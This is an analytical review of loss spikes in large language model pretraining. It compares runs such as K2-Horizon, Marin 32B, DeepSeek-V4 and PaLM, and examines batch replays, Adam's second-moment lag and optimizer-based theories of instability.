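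The K2 Team suspects that the learning-rate schedule affects whether loss spikes continue late in training. K2-V2's learning rate followed a cosine curve and began to fall soon after the start. All the K2-Horizon models except the 0.9B kept theirs at its peak until the end of pretraining. Oversized updates can make the loss jump, and a lower learning rate makes updates smaller, so late spikes should be suppressed when the rate falls but continue if it stays constant.

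The evidence points in that direction. If spikes were spread evenly, 40% of them would fall in the first 40% of the steps. The 7B and 3.7B models, which had constant learning rates, come close to that. The 0.9B model, the only one with a falling learning rate, had 61 of its 67 spike episodes in the first 40% of the steps.

Whether the effect is the right size is less clear. Leaving out warmup, the 0.9B model's learning rate after a fraction x of the run was

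η(x) = η(peak) × (0.55 + 0.45 cos πx).

At 40% of the way through the run (x = 0.4), the learning rate is still 69% of its peak. If the frequency of spikes were proportional to the learning rate, 65% of them would fall in the first 40% of the run. The share would be 79% if the frequency were proportional to the square of the learning rate, and 88% if it were proportional to the cube. To explain the observed 91%, the frequency would have to depend very steeply on the learning rate, or spikes would have to become rare below some threshold. A threshold is plausible, since a plain gradient step with learning rate η becomes unstable only when the curvature exceeds 2/η. But something else about the early training of this model could also have caused the spikes.

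Several differences could explain this. The 0.9B model had the highest peak learning rate, the smallest batch and the smallest vocabulary in its family. It trained on less than a quarter as many tokens as the 3.7B model, and it was not one of the four models trained on the same corpus.

The comparison between K2-V2 and the 32B model is better in one respect, because both had a peak learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. But K2-V2 had about twice as many parameters and half the batch size, and trained on 12 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion. It also used mostly natural text, while the K2-Horizon data included large amounts of synthetic text. Any of these differences could affect when spikes occur. "The vast majority" is also hard to test against a percentage, and the K2 Team says the spikes are concentrated in the first 30% of training in one passage and the first 40% in another.

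The 36B-A4B model doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because 67% of its episodes came in the first 40% of training despite a constant rate. But it had only 33 episodes, so a few more or fewer would change that share noticeably.

The flagship run's percentages look moderate partly because the K2 Team calculated them separately for each phase. Across all 450,000 steps, 71% of the episodes occurred in phase 1, which made up only 47% of the steps, so they were clearly concentrated early in training, when the learning rate was constant. On the accepted trajectory alone, phase 1's share is 54%, much closer to an even spread.

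Including erased branches distorts the timing because a spike that recurs when the same steps are replayed is counted again. The flagship run resumed more than fifty times from checkpoints near step 200,000, close to the end of phase 1. If 40 of the erased episodes came from this stretch, excluding them would raise the share of phase 1 episodes in the first 40% of the phase from 49% to about 58%. The published figure may therefore make the flagship's spikes look more evenly spread than they were.

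After pretraining, the flagship went through mid-training, a shorter continuation on selected data with longer sequences. The learning rate returned briefly to its old peak, fell to a tenth of that over the first 32,500 steps, and stayed there for the remaining 24,500. The K2 Team describes this stage as more stable, and its spikes were much smaller than those in pretraining. Ten of the twelve episodes barely crossed the threshold, with scores between 5.0 and 5.8.

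The spikes were not much rarer, however. There were twelve episodes in 57,000 steps, or about 21 per 100,000, compared with 30 per 100,000 in phase 2 of pretraining. The three rollbacks work out to about five per 100,000 steps, roughly the same rate as in phase 2. Lower learning rates were more clearly associated with smaller spikes than with fewer spikes, but even the link to size is uncertain because the data and sequence length also changed.

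In small models, Chen and colleagues found that higher learning rates and longer training both made the output logits grow more, and this growth preceded late divergences. This is some indirect evidence that a long run is more likely to become unstable if its learning rate never falls. But their experiments used a cosine decay schedule and some runs still diverged late, so lowering the learning rate doesn't guarantee stability if the peak is too high. These late divergences were also slow and permanent, unlike most of the K2-Horizon spikes.

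The hypothesis is reasonable but untested. It could be tested directly by training one model twice on identical batches, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and counting the spikes in each run. The 0.9B model would take the least compute, and the K2 Team has released its training code.

### Marin 32B and the spike that did not recover

Marin, an open project that builds language models, published an unusually frank account of its 32-billion-parameter run in 2025. The loss curve had visible spikes, and when the team posted it, some readers replied that the model was doomed. Others thought it was probably fine. The team leaned towards the second view, because the loss recovered within a few steps each time and the model was well ahead of Marin's earlier 8-billion-parameter model for the same amount of computing. (The data and the batch size were different, so this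 was only a rough check.)

The team tried three ways to get rid of the spikes anyway, but none made much difference. It lowered the gradient clipping threshold and skipped steps whose loss or gradient was far outside the usual range. It also limited the size of the updates, after noticing that an unusually large update came before every loss spike.

The loss then spiked and settled at a higher level than before. The spike was tiny in absolute terms, and on the same scale it looked no worse than the harmless ones. The team did not know why this one was different. They tried skipping the step where the trouble started, which did not help. They also tried replacing the optimizer with Muon, a newer method that updates each weight matrix as a whole. This looked promising at first, but the loss made a similar shift a little later.

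Finally, the team added QK-norm, which normalizes the query and key vectors in attention and so limits the attention logits. Changing a model's architecture this way usually means restarting training from scratch, but Marin kept the existing weights and optimizer state, inserted the normalization and warmed the learning rate up again. The loss jumped at first but returned to its previous level after about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps. It then settled slightly below that level, and the spikes stopped.

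This is good evidence that a team can make such a change mid-run, but weaker evidence that QK-norm stopped the spikes, because Marin warmed up the learning rate again at the same time and did not run a second branch with the new warmup alone. Still, the temporary reduction in the learning rate seems unlikely to explain lasting stability, and the earlier remedies had all failed. QK-norm also doesn't prevent every kind of spike. Chen and colleagues used it in all their runs and still saw brief spikes and late divergences.

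Marin's team knew about QK-norm but decided to train without it, partly because trial runs with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly. As with OPT, the trials did not predict what happened in the full run, even though Marin's 70-billion-parameter trial used a larger model than the run that failed.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the calmer runs

DeepSeek's latest models were unstable enough in training that the company built an automatic response. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "notable instability challenges" with two mixture-of-experts models, Flash (284 billion parameters, 32 trillion training tokens) and Pro (1.6 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens). The company found that rollbacks helped only temporarily because the spikes came back.

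DeepSeek traced the spikes to outliers (extremely large values) in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make them worse. The company describes a vicious cycle but does not explain its steps. An outlier may change which experts the router picks, this may disturb the next update, and the disturbed weights may then produce more outliers.

To break the cycle, DeepSeek used a method called Anticipatory Routing, which chooses each token's experts using earlier weights. Normally, the current weights both choose a token's experts and process the token. With Anticipatory Routing, the system fetches each batch some steps early, uses the weights at that point to choose the experts, and stores the choices. When it later trains on the batch, the current weights process the text using the stored choices, so a sudden change in the weights can't immediately alter the routing.

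Anticipatory Routing makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek used it only after the system detected a spike. The system rolled training back a short distance, trained with Anticipatory Routing for a while, and then returned to normal. The routing change made the second attempt different from the first, as skipping data had done for PaLM. DeepSeek also capped certain intermediate values in the expert layers at 10 throughout both runs, which removed the outliers directly.

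DeepSeek says that both measures worked but that it does not fully understand why. It doesn't report how many spikes or rollbacks occurred, so we can't tell whether DeepSeek-V4 was more or less stable than the K2-Horizon flagship. Its account does show that spikes were still frequent enough in 2026, at the largest publicly documented scale, to justify a dedicated system. Like the K2 Team, DeepSeek kept the learning rate constant for most of the run, but it doesn't say when the spikes occurred, so its run neither supports nor weakens the K2 Team's hypothesis.

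Other teams report far fewer spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 11 billion parameters per token, shows one isolated spike in the entire run. The claim is fairly convincing because the loss plot is unsmoothed and includes every step except the earliest ones, which the team left out for readability. The team attributes this stability to detailed logging of the optimizer and the individual experts, and to the fixes it made in response.

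The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions two spikes at the very beginning of training and traces them to abnormal text, such as sequences consisting of one repeated token. The loss also dipped at regular intervals because training reached duplicate documents at about the same place in each of the 16 parts of the data.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 400 billion tokens. The training software skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded 5. Two batches triggered this in about 81,000 steps, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88.

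*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2's April 2024 version of OLMo had sudden spikes in the loss and even more in the gradient norm. The gradient norm grew slowly during the run, and spikes became more frequent as it did. Early stability therefore does not guarantee stability later in a run, although most of K2-V2's spikes came early. Ai2 investigated the causes and changed its recipe for OLMo 2, including by removing text with repeated word sequences.

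*Olmo 3* (2025) largely follows the OLMo 2 recipe to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion. It plots both loss curves, which give an impression of each run but can't replace a count of spikes.

| Run | Year | Training tokens | Spikes | Rollbacks | What counts as a spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, flagship | 2026 | 15.1 trillion | 154 accepted, 222 erased | 40 | z-score of the loss above 5 |
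| *K2-Horizon*, five smaller models together | 2026 | 5.0 to 21.9 trillion each | 823 accepted, 117 erased | 65 | z-score of the loss above 5 |
| *K2-V2* | 2025 | 12.25 trillion | vast majority in first 40% | only for wide spikes | z-score of the loss above 5 |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | – | several brief, one without full recovery | – | visible on the curve |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, two models | 2026 | 32 and 33 trillion | recurring | automatic | automatic detection |
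| *Step 3.5 Flash* | 2026 | – | 1 | – | visible on a plot of every step |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | 2026 | – | 2, plus regular dips | – | visible on the curve |
| *OPEN-1B* | 2026 | 0.4 trillion | 2 | 10 skipped updates instead | gradient norm above 5 |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The K2 Team's rule counts a rise of 0.06 nats as a spike when the loss is steady, and nobody would notice a rise that small on a plot of a whole run. Someone counting by eye would find far fewer than 154 spikes on the K2-Horizon flagship's accepted trajectory, so the table does not show that the flagship was hundreds of times less stable than Step 3.5 Flash. The rule in *OPEN-1B* can undercount, because it does not use the loss and would miss a spike with a modest gradient norm.

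Even under the same rule, smaller jumps count as spikes in runs with larger batches, because larger batches make the loss fluctuate less. The flagship's batch was about 3.4 times as large as K2-V2's. If fluctuation falls with the square root of the batch size, a jump of the same height would score about 1.8 times as high in the flagship's run as in K2-V2's. Some of the flagship's weaker episodes would not have counted as spikes in K2-V2's run.

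Plots can also hide short spikes. One comparison of four K2-Horizon models shows the loss at every hundredth step, which is sensible for comparing long-term trends but gives a four-step spike only a 4% chance of appearing. Smoothing hides short spikes too. A one-step jump from 0.89 to 1.07 raises a 100-step average by 0.0018, which is too little to see. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence only against long spikes.

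Spike counts depend most on whether they include erased branches, the segments a team discards when it rolls back. A curve joined from the surviving segments omits the worst spikes, because those led to the rollbacks. For the flagship, a count based on the final curve alone would miss 222 of 376 episodes. K2-V2's histogram also includes erased branches, but the team first dropped those that had not deviated much from the accepted run. Readers of other reports often can't tell whether the plotted curve includes the discarded segments.

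Some teams intervene before a spike can develop. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that in the Ling runs, the software skipped the update when it detected a spike and mixed the affected data back into later batches at random. The team found that this made spikes less harmful, although they were difficult to eliminate completely. The loss curve from such a run can't show how many of the skipped updates would have led to a longer spike.

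"Rollback" also has more than one meaning. K2-V2's monitor "rolls back" to the most recent stable checkpoint, but in K2-Horizon the K2 Team would call this a restart if the checkpoint was no more than 250 steps back. A run reported as having zero rollbacks might therefore have had many restarts, or spikes after which the team decided to wait.

### Which runs are missing

The table contains no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it doesn't show how often their current models spike. The K2 Team complains in *K2-V2* that as the strongest models improve, details such as their training dynamics have increasingly become "black boxes". These three companies may have solved problems that the open teams still struggle with, but they may also train at scales where the problems are worse.

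The public record is also biased because most of these accounts describe runs that produced a model worth releasing. Teams have little reason to write about a run that fails beyond repair, and BigScience's account of its 104-billion-parameter model is a rare exception. This bias probably makes large-scale training look more stable than it is.

Comparing spike counts can also mislead because teams disclose different amounts. The K2 Team published its logs, scored every step and included the branches it discarded, and its models have the highest spike counts in the table. A team with an equally rough run could have released only a smoothed curve of the accepted trajectory and described the training as stable.

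## Are bad batches to blame?

When a team resumes a run after a spike, it has to decide whether to train on the same text again. Google skipped the batches around PaLM's spikes, while the K2 Team usually went back to the latest checkpoint and tried again. The better choice depends on what caused the spike. The batch may have contained something harmful, such as a corrupted file or a page of repeated symbols. Or the text may have been ordinary and the problem may have been in the model's state, meaning its weights and the optimizer's running averages. A spike could also require both a state close to instability and a batch that triggers the spike.

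Replaying part of the run can help to separate these explanations:

| Replay | Prediction if the data alone cause the spike | Prediction if the state alone causes it | Prediction if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches, same checkpoint | spike | spike | spike |
| Same batches, different checkpoint | spike | no spike, if the new state is healthy | usually no spike |
| Different batches, same checkpoint | no spike | spike | usually no spike |

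Replaying training with nothing changed does little to distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict another spike. The useful tests change either the batches or the checkpoint and keep the other fixed.

### PaLM's replay test

PaLM's training had roughly 20 loss spikes, by the count in *COPUS*. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes two useful tests that Google did on them. After a spike, the team restarted training from about 100 steps before it and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not come back. The team also trained on the skipped batches from a different model state, and they did not cause a spike.

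If the text alone had been at fault, the skipped batches should have caused spikes again, and if the model's state alone had been at fault, skipping them should not have helped. The evidence against the model's state alone is weaker, because any change of text could have moved the weights away from a spike. Still, the two results together best fit a combination of batch and state, and Molybog and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

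The replay rules out text so harmful that it makes any model of PaLM's size spike, but the text may still have contributed. Some batches may be much more likely than others to cause a spike, yet still cause none most of the time.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of clean replays. Suppose a batch would cause a spike in half of the states a model passes through. A single replay would then have a 50% chance of being clean, and five replays would have about a 3% chance of all being clean. Neither Molybog and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues, who also describe the test, report the number of replays.

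The test also can't show which part of the state mattered, because a different checkpoint has both different weights and different optimizer averages. To separate their effects, a team would have to keep the weights from just before a spike and replace only the averages.

Molybog and colleagues saw similar spikes in a 546-billion-parameter model that Meta trained with different hardware, code and data, so a flaw specific to Google's dataset is an unlikely explanation. Most of the Meta model's spikes disappeared within about a dozen steps without any skipping. A team that skips batches after every spike will therefore credit skipping with some recoveries that would have happened anyway.

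### Some text is riskier

The OPT and OLMo 2 teams both found that some kinds of text destabilize training more than others. For OPT, Zhang and colleagues used gradient-norm spikes in 1.3-billion-parameter models to screen the Pile, and kept only eight parts of it, including Wikipedia, patents and film subtitles.

This is weak evidence about loss spikes. Zhang and colleagues do not say which parts they dropped because of instability and which for other reasons, and the gradient norm often spikes without a spike in the loss. A test on small models may also miss text that destabilizes only large ones.

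*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that Ai2, while preparing OLMo 2, examined the batches where spikes had occurred and found many long runs of repeated n-grams. An n-gram here is any span of 1 to 13 tokens, so a document that repeats the same three-token string for half a page would qualify. The same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data.

Repeated text could plausibly cause a large gradient because its positions all push the weights the same way. If 1,000 positions each contribute a gradient of length 1, the sum has a length of 1,000 when the gradients all point in the same direction, but only about 32 (the square root of 1,000) when their directions are unrelated, because much of the sum cancels. Real text lies somewhere in between, but a page of one repeated string should be close to the first case.

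Repeats in the spike batches would be weak evidence by themselves, since ordinary batches might contain just as many. Ai2 therefore compared two runs, one of which left sequences with long repeats out of the loss, so that the model learned nothing from predicting them. That run still had some spikes in the gradient norm, but far fewer. For the final dataset, Ai2 removed every document with 32 or more repeated n-grams in a row and, as a second safeguard, still left sequences with long repeats out of the loss.

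Removing repeated text prevents some spikes, so in that sense it does cause them. But Ai2's other observations are consistent with PaLM's replay. A sequence that caused a spike in one data order could cause none after the team reshuffled the data. Sequences linked to a spike also appeared in other batches that did not spike.

The filter also did not stop the gradient norm from growing slowly, a trend that had accompanied more frequent spikes in the earlier OLMo model. Removing the repeats seems to have eliminated some triggers for spikes, but not whatever made the model increasingly sensitive.

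Mellum2's two early spikes support the same conclusion as Ai2's comparison, but they are weaker evidence because the developers identified the abnormal text after the spikes occurred.

### K2-Horizon's replays around step 199,538

The largest K2-Horizon run includes a long series of replays that nobody planned as an experiment. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is higher than the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at nearly the same step. *K2-Horizon* reports ten resumes, six of which reached step 199,538. Five of those six spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

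The K2 Team then rolled back to step 196,000, and training passed the same stretch without a spike. Four later resumes at step 199,500 also passed it, presumably from the new checkpoint saved there after the rollback. The K2 Team calls these runs replays and mentions no skipped data, so the batches were probably the same throughout. If so, training on them spiked in five of six attempts from the old state and in none of the five after the rollback. Without those five runs, an engineer might well have blamed the batch.

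That is good evidence that the state mattered, but it is weaker than eleven independent trials would be, because the attempts come from only two histories of the model.

The original run and the replay from step 196,000 most likely differed in rounding. When thousands of GPUs add up gradients, the order of the additions can vary, and in limited precision the order slightly changes the sum. These differences had 38 steps to build up before the spike when training restarted from step 199,500, but more than 3,500 when it restarted from step 196,000. They may also explain why one of the six earlier attempts got past the spike.

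Spikes then recurred at later steps, near 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

A single bad batch can't explain this series of spikes, since the model had already passed the original one. Several bad batches within about 1,000 steps could, but that would be a strange coincidence in well-shuffled data, and they would still have to be harmless after a rollback. Searching those batches for repeated sequences, as Ai2 did, would help rule this out. A simpler explanation is that the model remained close to instability throughout, and that a rollback changed its path enough to get past one difficult point but not always the next.

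The K2 Team similarly lets its loss monitor resume training from the same checkpoint repeatedly, so that repeated failures at one step alert an engineer that the checkpoint may be bad. The engineer then decides how far to roll back.

The chemistry models in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* give some independent support. Their developers could not trace the spikes to any particular training example, and the spikes appeared with several tokenizers, which split the same molecules into different tokens. The developers prevented the spikes with two changes that don't remove any data: moving the normalization step to before each layer and shortening the averaging window for squared gradients.

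### Skipping batches and masking tokens

Skipping a batch can work either because it keeps harmful text away from the model or because it delays the failure until another batch triggers it. Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 162 million parameters. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier.

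The spikes came back a few steps later on other batches. In both versions of the experiment, the average output logit also kept swinging sharply, as it does during these spikes. This is what we would expect if the state is the main problem and many different batches can expose it.

*Every FLOP Counts* likewise attributes the Ling models' spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimizer's state. The training software returned skipped text to later batches and, if a spike persisted, also lowered the learning rate for that step. Returning the text could have served as a large replay test. The paper reports a smoother loss curve, but not how often the returned text caused a second spike, which would help show whether the text itself was to blame.

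Chen and colleagues then looked at individual tokens and found that, during a spike, a few tokens with losses above 100 nats accounted for most of the jump in average loss. In a batch of 262,144 tokens, about 520 tokens (0.2%) with a loss of 600 nats each would raise the average by 1.2 nats, even if the model predicted every other token as well as before.

Excluding the highest-loss tokens from training, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the major loss spikes but slowed the model's learning throughout. One reason may be that rare words and surprising facts have high loss, as garbage text does, so the filter also removes some of the text the model could learn most from.

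The token with the highest loss at the peak of one spike was ordinary. The model had to predict "ery" after a passage ending in "Command", which would complete the word "Commandery". It gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss at that position was 610 nats. When Chen and colleagues replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7, although "ery" makes no sense after a comma. The standard deviation of the logits fell from about 122 to 7, which is normal for this model outside a spike.

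Other replacements, including a blank space, had a similar effect. A filter could hardly have identified this text in advance, because there is nothing wrong with it. Chen and colleagues found no pattern in the affected tokens that a team could use during a real run.

Chen and colleagues' clearest evidence for the role of the state comes from changing the model. All five runs spiked when the model used normalization without a learned scale. When they added one and kept the random seeds and all other settings the same, no run spiked. If the same seed also meant the same order of batches, as it normally does, the text that accompanied the spikes caused none in a slightly different model.

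These results may not carry over to large runs, because Chen and colleagues provoked the spikes with very high learning rates. One was 0.15, almost 200 times the peak rate of the smallest K2-Horizon model. They acknowledge that spikes in larger models under normal settings might behave differently. Many modern models already have the learned scale, so its absence can't be the general cause of spikes.

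### Trigger and susceptibility

The evidence makes more sense if "cause" covers both a trigger and a susceptibility. The trigger is the batch, or even the few tokens, at which the loss jumps. The susceptibility is the training state that turns an ordinary disturbance into a spike. Bad batches are sometimes triggers, but in the cases where a team tried the same text on a different training state, the text alone did not cause a spike.

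This also explains why a remedy that works in some cases can fail in others. Filtering out repeated text reduces the number of triggers, so a model that is only slightly susceptible may train without trouble. In a highly susceptible model, normal text can trigger a spike, so if one batch is removed, the next sets it off. Molybog and colleagues report that skipping batches works well only early in training, because spikes become more frequent later. K2-Horizon was resumed more than forty times from one checkpoint, which helped less than a single rollback of 500 steps.

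Data can also change how susceptible a model is to spikes. Molybog and colleagues link spikes to an earlier condition in which gradients shrink to almost nothing in some layers. In smaller experiments, they found that high-quality text with less variety prevented this condition. BLOOM's cleaner data might therefore have helped both by removing triggers and by keeping the model more stable. Replaying the batches around a spike would reveal only the first effect, because the second builds up over thousands of steps.

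When a spike recurs on replay, researchers can stop just before it and examine the weights to study what happens inside the model. The recurrence shows only that a certain state, followed by certain batches, tends to produce a high loss. Either an oversized update or the failure of an attention pattern that copies names would have that effect. Even in the "Commandery" case, where we know the exact token and its logits, that information does not show whether the error began in an early layer or the final one.

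Only one attempt from K2-Horizon's old checkpoint got past step 199,538. It started from the same weights as the five that spiked and probably used the same batches, so a researcher could compare its attention patterns with theirs, step by step, to see which computations changed before the loss rose. But the K2 Team usually keeps only one checkpoint in every 5,000 steps for the long term, so it has probably deleted the one from step 199,500.

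## How does the optimizer turn a change in the gradient into a spike?

A batch can raise the loss on later batches only by changing the weights, and the optimizer determines how large that change is. Adam bases the size of each step on running averages of past gradients. If the gradients change quickly, the averages are out of date, and the steps can become several times too large.

### Adam's update

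For each weight w, Adam keeps two running averages of that weight's gradient g:

m(t) = β1 · m(t−1) + (1 − β1) · g(t)

v(t) = β2 · v(t−1) + (1 − β2) · g(t)²

It then updates the weight:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · m(t) / (√v(t) + ε)

The average m, or first moment, smooths noise in the gradient, and the average v, or second moment, tracks the gradient's typical squared size. The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam applies a correction that matters only early in training. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

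If the gradient stays constant for a long time, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. Their ratio is then 1 or −1, so the weight moves by η per step, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 1,000. Layers with small gradients can therefore learn as fast as layers with large ones, but only while v is up to date.

*COPUS* calls β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.95 standard practice for pretraining language models. PyTorch's default β2 is 0.999, which makes v respond about fifty times more slowly.

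### When the second moment lags

Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. After k steps at the new level, the update, in units of the learning rate, is

(10 − 9 · 0.9^k) / √(100 − 99 · β2^k).

| Steps after the jump | Update with β2 = 0.95 | Update with β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 17 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
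| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

With β2 = 0.95, both averages adjust at a similar pace and the update hardly changes. With β2 = 0.999, m approaches 10 within about twenty steps while v still mostly reflects the old gradients. Adam divides m by the square root of v, so the weight then moves at up to five times the normal speed.

The lag is most dangerous when the gradients grow and stay large for several steps. A single abnormal batch does less harm because the update on that step can't exceed 3.3 times the learning rate with β2 = 0.999, or 1.03 times with β2 = 0.95, however large the jump in the gradient.

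### Evidence from models of images and text

*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, looks for this lag in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The measure is

RMS = √(average of g²/v),

where the average runs over all the weights in one layer. It stays near 1 when v is accurate. If every gradient in a layer jumped from 1 to 10, the RMS would be 9.5 one step later with β2 = 0.999, and 4.1 with β2 = 0.95.

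Wortsman and colleagues trained models of two sizes for 20,000 steps at several values of β2. They counted an RMS spike whenever the RMS of the patch embedding, the layer that turns pieces of the image into vectors, reached 2.3.

| β2 | RMS spikes, ViT-Huge | Loss spikes, ViT-Huge | RMS spikes, ViT-Large | Loss spikes, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 25 | 7 | 52 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 41 | 8 | 29 | 4 |
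| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 30 loss spikes, 27 came one to eight steps after an RMS spike, according to the per-run counts (the main text gives 28). A loss spike had about a 1% probability of falling in such a window by chance. Wortsman and colleagues concluded that most of the exceptions were ordinary fluctuations that their rule had wrongly counted as loss spikes.

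The lag likely helped cause the spikes in these models, because lowering β2 reduced both kinds of spike and β2 affects training only through v. The timing alone would not show this, since something else could have disturbed both the gradients and the loss.

But the lag alone is not enough. There were 173 RMS spikes and only 30 loss spikes, so an outdated v usually did not produce a loss spike. The relationship also depended on which layer was measured. When Wortsman and colleagues measured the RMS in an attention layer in the middle of ViT-Huge, none of the 15 loss spikes followed an RMS spike.

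These results may not carry over to language models. The CLIP runs had a high learning rate and, by default, no gradient clipping. Their loss spikes nearly disappeared at β2 = 0.95, but OPT-175B's loss diverged even though Meta used the same value. Marin's team did see an unusually large update before each loss spike in its 32-billion-parameter model, but large updates can have other causes.

### Molybog's theory of vanishing gradients

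Molybog and colleagues propose one such cause, which involves ε. They analysed four language models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, all trained with β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The largest model had prominent spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the two smaller models had no spikes.

In this theory, a layer near the input has already learned useful features, so its gradients become very small. If a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻¹⁰, the update is 10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸) times the learning rate, or about 1% of it. The ε of 10⁻⁸ in the denominator has practically frozen the weight. If one batch then brings a gradient of 10⁻⁷, the update rises to 31% of the learning rate in a single step. If the gradient stays there, the update reaches 91%.

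A step of 91% of the learning rate is normal for one weight, but it causes trouble when a whole layer moves this way at once. In a healthy layer, a weight's gradient often changes sign from one step to the next, so much of it cancels in m. For unrelated gradients of equal size, the typical ratio of m to √v is 0.23. In a frozen layer, the weights hardly change and a large batch averages away most of the noise, so each weight gets nearly the same gradient at every step. The ratio is then close to 1 or −1 for every weight, and a histogram of the ratios has two peaks instead of one.

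While the gradients are far below ε, the updates remain tiny and the two peaks have no effect. Meanwhile the other layers keep changing, until some batch requires different features from the frozen layer. That layer's gradients then rise above ε, and all its weights start moving at close to the full learning rate. The loss rises and the gradients rise with it, which brings the updates even closer to full size. Molybog and colleagues compare the process to a chain reaction. It ends when the gradients vary so much from step to step that they cancel again.

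Measurements around two spikes in the 546-billion-parameter model fit this description. Gradients in the early layers were normally orders of magnitude smaller than those in later layers, and in four layers the norm was well below ε. The early layers' gradients grew one step before the loss did. Histograms with two peaks appeared only in the two unstable models, and in more of their layers as training went on. According to the theory, skipping a batch can help because it removes the event that starts the chain reaction.

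Most of this evidence is observational. The largest model was deeper than the smallest and was trained with a batch 32 times as large, so the comparison can't separate the effects of model size, depth and batch size. The histograms sometimes changed from two peaks to one and back without a visible loss spike. Molybog and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict which spikes the loss will recover from, and that showing Adam is responsible would take a similar run with a different optimizer. In early experiments, they lowered ε or reset the optimizer's averages when two peaks began to form. This kept the peaks from developing, but they don't report whether it prevented loss spikes.

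The mathematical part of the argument is weaker. It relies on the claim that a random vector with many entries is almost perpendicular to the vector of its signs, so updates of 1 and −1 would hardly follow the gradient. That claim is not true in general. If the entries follow a bell curve, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is √(2/π), or about 0.8, however many entries there are.

Molybog and colleagues model the curvature of the loss as a random matrix and conclude that updates with two peaks need a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of weights. But the optimizer Lion also produces updates with two peaks, because apart from weight decay it moves every weight up or down by the same amount at each step. Wortsman and colleagues used Lion to train ViT-Huge, which has a billion parameters, and Lion did only slightly worse than AdamW. Updates with two peaks therefore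 don't make training diverge by themselves, although they might still do so in a layer that has been frozen for a long time.

The two accounts also lead to opposite advice about β2. Wortsman and colleagues would lower it so that v adjusts faster. Molybog and colleagues suggest averaging over more steps, so that the two peaks form only if the gradients stay correlated for longer. They write that reducing β1 and β2 would do this, but reducing them averages over fewer steps. Training the same large model with several values of β2 could help decide between the two accounts.

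### Why a larger step can raise the loss

Neither account fully explains why a larger step should raise the loss instead of lowering it faster. The outcome depends on whether the curvature exceeds 2/η, the stability limit for plain gradient descent with learning rate η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the weights' distance from it. At a curvature of 25, each step overshoots so far that it multiplies the distance by 1.5.

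In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, which is how a spike can end. The two-weight model in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, whose loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, shows this step by step. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and these points form a curved valley floor. The curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². With η = 0.95, the limit is 2.11. Starting from w₁ = 1.6 and w₂ = 0.4, gradient descent takes these steps:

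| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 0.95 | 0.208 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 1.16 | −0.12 | 0.645 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.013 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.015 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.008 | 2.26 |

The spike moves the weights to the flatter region. On the valley floor, the curvature equals 2 + (w₁ − w₂)², so the floor is flattest where the two weights are equal. Each step multiplies the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 + η(w₁w₂ − 1). At the top of the spike, w₁w₂ − 1 is −1.14 and this factor is −0.08, so the difference shrinks from 1.27 to −0.10 in one step. The weights then settle close to the flattest point.

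With a very small learning rate, the weights would have reached the floor without a spike, at a point where the curvature is about 3.1. That point would be unstable at η = 0.95. If η were above 1, the curvature limit would be below 2, and no part of the floor would be flat enough for the weights to settle. This example does not show whether reaching a flatter region helps a language model learn.

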